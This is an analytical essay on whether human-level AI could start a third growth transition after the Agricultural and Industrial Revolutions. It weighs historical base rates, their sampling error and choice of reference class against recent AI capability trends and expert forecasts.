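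Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would usually require lasting global cooperation, which would get harder as training became cheaper. They also note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year. Hammond replies that China was catching up from a much lower level, and that today's institutions couldn't cope with growth of 30% a year. Even local opposition can slow AI development. It led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to press reports cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

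The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on slow adoption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

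The comparison is stronger for tools than for human-level AI. A firm could give a machine that does a whole job the same duties and accounts as a human colleague, with much less redesign than a tool would need. This advantage wouldn't help much in a hospital or a court, where someone has to take legal responsibility, or in a firm whose managers don't trust the machine. Hammond expects AI to spread in a series of waves that together speed up growth a great deal, but only for a time. If he is right, most people might consider human-level AI a revolution even if it doesn't start a lasting mode of faster growth.

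### Growth and AI research so far

World growth figures show no sign of a transition yet. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put growth at 3.3% in 2024 and forecast 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3% a year.

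These results fit slow adoption, but they are weak evidence about human-level AI. The argument for explosive growth is about machines that replace workers and that firms can build in any number, while present systems mostly help workers who are still needed.

One would expect the loop to appear first in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in computing power or human staff. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points to the index. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double the effective research effort, or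 increase it by about 15% per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. From these figures, they estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. At that rate, a 4.5-point gain raises research effort by about half, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

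The calculation is very rough. It pairs a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the test score of another. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the effect is only 4% per point. But an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect, which they believe is rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

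Such an acceleration might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. AI might improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and other tasks with answers that computers can check, but much more slowly at running a business. Progress in AI would then speed up while world growth stayed near 3%. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions were changes in growth, so this would not be a third transition of the same kind.

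Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and data, which improve AI further. This loop already operates within individual firms, and it could accelerate AI progress even if automated research never became self-sustaining.

### Capability first, growth later

The dates of the revolutions depend on whether one looks at inventions or at economic growth. In Hanson's model, farming becomes dominant several thousand years after people first domesticated cereals. Britain had steam engines early in the 18th century, well before world growth changed much.

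A similar delay is likely for AI. Open Philanthropy explained that its forecasts of transformative AI are for when a huge impact becomes more or less certain, rather than when it has happened. It suggested that the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, though most were still to come. Cunningham and colleagues similarly count a research task as automatable once AI can do it as well as a person at the same cost, even if firms go on employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

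The two revolutions give a base rate for changes in growth, but forecasts of human-level AI are usually about what AI can do. Suppose growth changes exactly 20 years after human-level AI arrives. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, its arrival between 2027 and 2036 would mean a transition between 2047 and 2056. MTAIR's rule gives a 2.8% probability of a transition in those years if none has happened before 2047, almost the same as the 2.9% it gives for 2027 to 2036. A 20-year delay therefore makes little difference to the probability.

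The delay between human-level AI and faster growth matters much more for what counts as evidence. If the delay is 20 years, steady growth in 2026 shows only that human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2006, which nobody doubts. Someone who relies on growth figures to tell whether human-level AI exists could therefore recognize it decades late. Even after it arrives, the growth expected of a third revolution might take decades to appear, or never come.

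A third transition could also begin before human-level AI arrives. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes once AI has automated software research and 5% of the other sectors, which is well short of human-level AI. Human-level AI would then be one of the transition's results rather than its cause.

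## How much two cases can show

Even a forecaster who accepts output as the right unit, and human-level AI as the likely next transition, has only two events to estimate from. MTAIR's rate is 2 in 14, or about 14% per doubling. With only two events, chance alone could make this estimate several times too high or too low, whereas 200 events in 1,400 doublings would give the same rate much more precisely.

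### The range around two events

Suppose transitions happen at random, at a constant average rate per doubling. The number of them in any stretch of history then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare and independent events. If the stretch should contain m events on average, the probability of exactly k is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

An exact 95% range for m leaves out values that would make the actual count very surprising. For two events, it runs from 0.242, where two or more events would have had a 2.5% chance, to 7.22, where two or fewer would have had a 2.5% chance. Dividing by 14 doublings gives a rate of between 1.7% and 52% per doubling, a thirtyfold range. At 3% growth, ten years contain 0.43 of a doubling, so the chance of a transition in ten years is between 0.7% and 20%.

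The estimate of 14% is also biased upwards, because the count stops at the Industrial Revolution. Suppose the true rate is one transition per ten doublings, so that two transitions take 20 doublings on average. If they take 10, the estimate is 20%, and if they take 30, it is 6.7%. These two waits average 20 doublings, but the estimates average 13%, which is above the true rate of 10%. Over all possible waits, dividing two transitions by the doublings they took gives twice the true rate on average. Dividing one transition by the 14 doublings corrects this and gives 7%.

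Leaving out the seven or so doublings since 1840 also biases the estimate. Including them gives 2 in 21, or 9.5%. This count ends today instead of at a revolution, so the first correction doesn't apply.

| Method | Estimated rate per doubling | 95% range | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in 14 doublings | 14% | 1.7% to 52% | 6% (0.7% to 20%) |
| The same, corrected for stopping at an event | 7% | 1.7% to 40% | 3% (0.7% to 16%) |
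| Two in 21 doublings | 9.5% | 1.2% to 34% | 4% (0.5% to 14%) |

The uncertain number of doublings before farming matters much less than this. Across MTAIR's range of 2 to 10, the last estimate moves only between 12% and 8%.

A forecaster who needs one number can average over the whole range. If every order of magnitude for the rate seemed equally plausible before looking at the record, then after two transitions in 21 doublings the chance of getting through another t doublings without one is

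(21 / (21 + t))²

This gives a 4% chance of a transition in ten years and a 24% chance by the end of 2100. So the sampling error doesn't by itself justify a much higher or lower forecast for the next decade. But because of that error, two people could start from 1% and 10%, and neither would find a strong reason in the historical record to adopt the other's forecast.

These ranges also assume that the forecaster could have found any number of revolutions, including none. But anyone able to reconstruct world output over 300,000 years probably lives in an industrial society, and so would find both the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions in the past even if such changes were extremely rare. The true rate may therefore be lower than the count suggests. We have no obvious way to correct for this, since we have only one human history.

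### Forecasting the second revolution from the first

The only proper test the record allows is to forecast the wait for industry from the wait for farming. With MTAIR's 6 doublings before farming and 8 between farming and industry, the second wait was r = 1.33 times as long as the first. If the rate is constant, the chance of a second wait no longer than this is r/(1 + r), which puts it at the 57th percentile of the forecast. Using 2 or 10 doublings before farming instead of 6 puts it at the 80th or 44th percentile. Measured in calendar years, the second wait was only at the 4th percentile.

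So measuring the waits in doublings passes the test and measuring them in calendar years does badly, but the test is very easy to pass. A forecaster who knew only the length of the first wait would have given an 80% range for the second of one ninth to nine times that length. That is 0.7 to 54 doublings, which at the average pace of the farming era would put the Industrial Revolution between about 9000 BC and about AD 65,000.

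The test isn't independent either. The people who proposed counting in doublings already knew how long both waits had been, and a unit that made the waits look very different would have attracted little interest. Counting in person-years also passes the test.

The lack of a third transition so far is consistent with the method but gives it little support. After two transitions in 14 doublings, the chance of seven more doublings without one is (14/21)², or 44%. At 3% growth, it would take almost another thousand years without a transition for that chance to fall below 5%, so the method could not have failed this test by now.

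### Which changes count as revolutions

Counting only two revolutions means first deciding which other events to exclude. Language, cities, writing, printing, electricity and computers all changed how people live and work, and each could reasonably be called a revolution.

Even the Industrial Revolution can be counted as more than one event. Scientific American's *Not So Revolutionary* describes a first industrial revolution from the 1770s to the 1860s, which produced the steam engine, the locomotive and the telegraph. A second, from the 1870s to the 1910s, produced the telephone, the internal-combustion engine and the electric light bulb. People sometimes hail more recent inventions as a third.

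The table divides the number of entries in each of several such lists by the same 21 doublings and assumes 3% future growth. The resulting rates are for comparison, and nobody has proposed them as forecasts.

| Events admitted | Number | Rate per doubling | Chance of another in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 1 | 4.8% | 2% |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 9.5% | 4% |
| Farming and three industrial revolutions | 4 | 19% | 8% |
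| Farming, industry, language, cities, writing, printing, electricity and computers | 8 | 38% | 15% |

The longer lists give higher probabilities because they include smaller events. A forecast from the last row may therefore be for something only as important as printing.

Researchers interested in very large changes chose the two revolutions already knowing which past changes had turned out to be largest, so the two are not a random sample. Hanson was looking for large changes in the growth of output. Karnofsky used the revolutions to define transformative AI. MTAIR treats them as the only examples of radical change for all of civilisation, and Davidson assumes that two transformative events have occurred.

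The estimate still has some value despite this hindsight. A forecaster could rank all 21 doublings by how much growth accelerated during each. If the next doubling is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of 22, so its chance of being in the top two is 2 in 22, or 9.1%, almost the same as the simple count. But the same argument gives a 5 in 22 chance of being in the top five. Choosing the largest changes in hindsight therefore does determine the answer in one respect, because the forecaster sets the rate by deciding how many changes to include. The rate applies only to changes at least as large as the smallest one included.

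To count as another such event, a change must be at least as large as the smaller of the two revolutions. On De Long's averages, the smaller was the Industrial Revolution, which made growth about 35 times as fast. If output instead doubled six times in the 290,000 years before farming, the smaller was the Agricultural Revolution, which made growth about 33 times as fast. A rise in world growth from 3% to 30% a year is a tenfold change, so it falls short either way. If a tenfold change is enough, the forecaster should look for other tenfold changes in the past. De Long's figures may contain one within the farming era, since output grew at least nine times as fast between 5000 BC and AD 1 as in the five thousand years before. That could be a separate event or a late effect of the first farms, and the ancient data are too poor to tell.

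Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* starts from inventions instead of growth. He lists inventions that people might have expected to be transformative and estimates the share that were. He begins with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so that a short list can't give a chance of exactly 0% or 100%. His estimates run from 1.25% to 17.8%, depending on the list, with a weighted average of about 14%. He acknowledges that what counts as a major invention is subjective. The estimates give the chance that an invention transforms society once it exists, so they can't predict when human-level AI will arrive. But they show that the choice of cases can change the answer fourteenfold, even with a list much longer than two.

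### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and it may be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one risk of a heart attack as a smoker and another as a runner. An insurer can look up records of people who are both, but there are no past arrivals of human-level AI to look up.

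Alan Hájek, one of the philosophers who reviewed Davidson's report, had written a well-known paper on the subject, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007). Many philosophers had thought that the problem arose only for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects the main rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, as long as they are meant to guide what we expect. He holds that the basic kind of probability is conditional, the chance of one thing given another. On this view, the 3% from the two revolutions is the chance of a third given certain assumptions about which events are alike, and a more careful count would not make it the unconditional chance of human-level AI.

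Forecasters argue over the outside view, which is a more practical version of the same dispute. In its defence, Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who thought the outside view much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. He also cites *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, which reports that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

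Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* to people who name a reference class and then treat the question as settled. Freitas-Groff replies that naming a class should only start a discussion. Another complaint is that the method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff finds this complaint informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, and the exchange at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low number.

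He used different reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, and his estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The high estimates depend heavily on comparing AI's effect on humans with humans' effect on other species.

The best defence of such a weak starting point is that people who reject it usually rely on a hidden one. Freitas-Groff suggests that it may be only a feeling that the event is unlikely, "e.g. 1%". That number is no better founded than 2 in 21, and it is harder to criticise because nobody can see what went into it. This justifies stating the base rate but not giving it much weight. A base rate drawn from two events deserves much less weight than one drawn from the hundreds of similar projects that a planner can often consult.

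### Other classes used for the same forecast

Comparing the result with other reference classes reduces the dependence on two events. Davidson considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. His conservative estimate is that such a field has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century, which means a first-year chance of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, which means a first-year chance of 1/50. He finds a first-year chance below 1/3000 hard to defend. His list leaves out failures, which he tries to allow for in the conservative estimate.

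MTAIR uses the same class but counts differently. Its example has three projects: nuclear energy, which took about 8 years, the internet, which took about 30, and a cure for cancer, which researchers have sought for about 50 years without success. That is two successes in 88 years of effort, or 2.3% a year. MTAIR offers this only as an illustration. With so short a list, the rate can change a lot when one project is added. Adding fusion power, which physicists have pursued for about 75 years without building a commercial power station, lowers it to 1.2%.

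Davidson also considers applying his method to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020. He supposes there were ten, and expects an average of less than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If the method gave each a first-year chance of success much above 1/100, it would predict too many arrivals. A stricter version of the argument lowers the limit to 1/300.

The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson thinks this class has the best data but is the least informative, because he doubts that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

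The table compares the classes, assuming human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. The forecasts use one virtual success and count from 1956, except for MTAIR's figure for the revolutions, which counts from 1840.

| Reference class | Yearly chance before any failures | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| The two revolutions, MTAIR's estimate | 0.7% | 3% |
| The two revolutions, as a ceiling | 1/130 | 4.8% |
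| Ambitious research projects, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
| Ambitious research projects, central estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious research projects, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Ambitious research projects, MTAIR's three examples | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, as a ceiling | 1/300 to 1/100 | 2.6% to 5.6% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4% |

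Most of the forecasts are between about 3% and 8%, although they draw on very different histories. Some of this agreement comes from the formula. After 70 years of failure, even a starting chance of 1/2 gives only 12% for the next ten years, so no reference class could have produced a high forecast. The formula doesn't limit how low a forecast can be, so the agreement at the low end means a little more.

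One clear advantage of the research projects over the revolutions is that they bear directly on whether researchers will build human-level AI, so a forecast based on them doesn't require a view about what AI would do to economic growth.

### What counts as a trial

All these forecasts treat history as a series of attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. A common objection is that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on electric light for centuries without any chance of producing a bulb. By the early 19th century, inventors had working arc lamps and glowing wires, and by the 1870s, when Edison began, someone would probably have made a good bulb soon even without him. On this view, most inventions are impossible until other discoveries make them possible, and almost inevitable soon after. An average chance over the whole period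 would therefore be too high for the early years and too low for the later ones.

Some research does resemble a series of trials. Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant materials for its filaments, and nobody could have predicted which would last. But this testing occupied a short period at the end of a long history, and the objection is to using a single rate for that whole history.

Davidson accepts that the model is unrealistic, but says a forecaster who thinks AI had no chance in its first decade can start counting in 1966. Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several separate tasks, sometimes in a fixed order. These give a very low chance in the early years, but after 20 to 50 years of research their forecasts are within a factor of two of the simple model's. Davidson assumes nothing about how many tasks are already complete, so after a few decades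 the models give some chance that only one or two remain.

Davidson's main answer is that the framework doesn't depend on literal trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to a curve showing how likely AGI is to need more than 50, 100 or 300 years of effort. He argues that someone can judge this curve directly, without thinking about trials. A critic would then have to propose a different curve, and Davidson expects most reasonable curves to give similar results, because the choice of inputs affects the results more than the curve's shape does.

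This seems a good answer for AI research, which has a starting date and people who are trying to succeed. It works less well for the rate that MTAIR takes from the two revolutions. Foragers weren't attempting agriculture, and if the end of the ice age made farming possible, the chance of agriculture starting was close to zero for most of the first wait and high at the end. There would then be little reason to give the next wait the average rate of the last two, though one could still draw a smooth curve for it.

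Davidson also describes limits to the framework. It is of little use when someone can measure how much of the work is finished, as engineers could when they forecast the number of transistors on a chip. It also works badly when a forecaster is confident that AGI will arrive by a certain point. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI needs at least 10^20 calculations and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the rule makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23, near the bottom of the range. The probability curve has such a long tail that 90% of the probability can fall below 10^40 only if most of it falls near the start.

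### Weighing the base rate against evidence about AI

Whether AI progress is measurable in this way decides how much a base rate should count. Bayes' rule gives the exchange between the two most simply in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if human-level AI is near ÷ its probability if human-level AI is not near)

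MTAIR's rule gives a probability of 10/339, or about 3%, that human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2036. That is odds of 10 to 329, so raising the forecast to 50% would require evidence about 33 times as likely if human-level AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Evidence 3.7 times as likely would raise the forecast to 10%, and evidence 11 times as likely would raise it to 25%.

Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if human-level AI is near than if it is not, would together multiply the odds that it is near by 32. But progress in programming, mathematics and long computer tasks largely comes from the same growth in computing power and the same training methods, so treating them as independent would count much of the same evidence several times.

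In 2021, Davidson thought the AI systems of the time gave a reason to lower forecasts for the next few years. He wrote that AI was not close to matching people at tasks such as being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. AI's record in 2025 and 2026 has considerably weakened that argument, at least for research and software.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR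 warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything beyond that.

The January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Going from 16 hours to a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. AI systems would then be able to complete year-long software tasks half the time by around the end of 2027 if the faster trend continued, or around the end of 2029 if the slower one did.

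The size of the factor depends mostly on how likely progress like this would be if human-level AI were still far away. Suppose it was 90% likely if human-level AI arrives by 2036. A factor of 33 then requires it to have been less than 3% likely otherwise. Someone who thinks software is unusually easy for AI, because computers can check the results, might put the second probability at 30%. The factor is then 3, and the forecast rises only from 3% to 8%. At 10%, the factor is 9 and the forecast is about 21%.

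Tests outside the benchmarks support some of this caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases prove as little here as in economic history. But a system that can build an experiment and can't yet tell whether it answers the question lacks a research skill that timed tasks may not measure.

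The record of AI capabilities therefore seems strong enough to raise the base rate several times over, and clearly strong enough to show that 3% is too low as a final forecast. It supports a factor of 33 only if we expect the gains in software to carry over to most other cognitive work. That expectation is reasonable, but we can't infer it from the two revolutions.

This calculation also does not reduce the sampling error. The range for 2 in 21 gave a ten-year chance of between 0.5% and 14%. Evidence with a factor of 33 would move a forecaster who started at 0.5% to 14%, and one who started at 14% to 84%.

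### Expert and crowd forecasts

Forecasters who consider all the evidence give much earlier dates than the base rate does, but they use different definitions. Neither of two definitions on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a system to hold a job. A "weakly general" AI is a single system that passes a text-based Turing test, a test of language understanding and a school mathematics exam, and can learn a particular video game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

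The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast | Median date |
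|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI (July 2026) | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo (early 2026) | 2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Two transitions in 21 doublings, at 3% growth | about 2230 |
| MTAIR's rule for the two revolutions | about 2355 |

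The last two dates are for any third transition, and they are of little use as predictions because they assume that nothing relevant changes for centuries. They show how much of the other forecasts must come from evidence about AI. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of their panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, compared with 18% from MTAIR's rule. Moving from 18% to 80% requires multiplying the odds by about 18. The Metaculus date implies a chance above 50% of a general system by 2036, which requires multiplying the odds by more than 33.

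The medians also come with a lot of uncertainty. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050, so he gives at least a one in ten chance to dates after 2050, which most people would consider late. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which would make 2050 too late even under its strict definition.

Davidson recommends moving an estimate towards expert surveys in proportion to how much one trusts them. But the experts have seen the same capability results as the forecaster, so multiplying the base rate by one factor for AI capabilities and another for the surveys would count much of that evidence twice.
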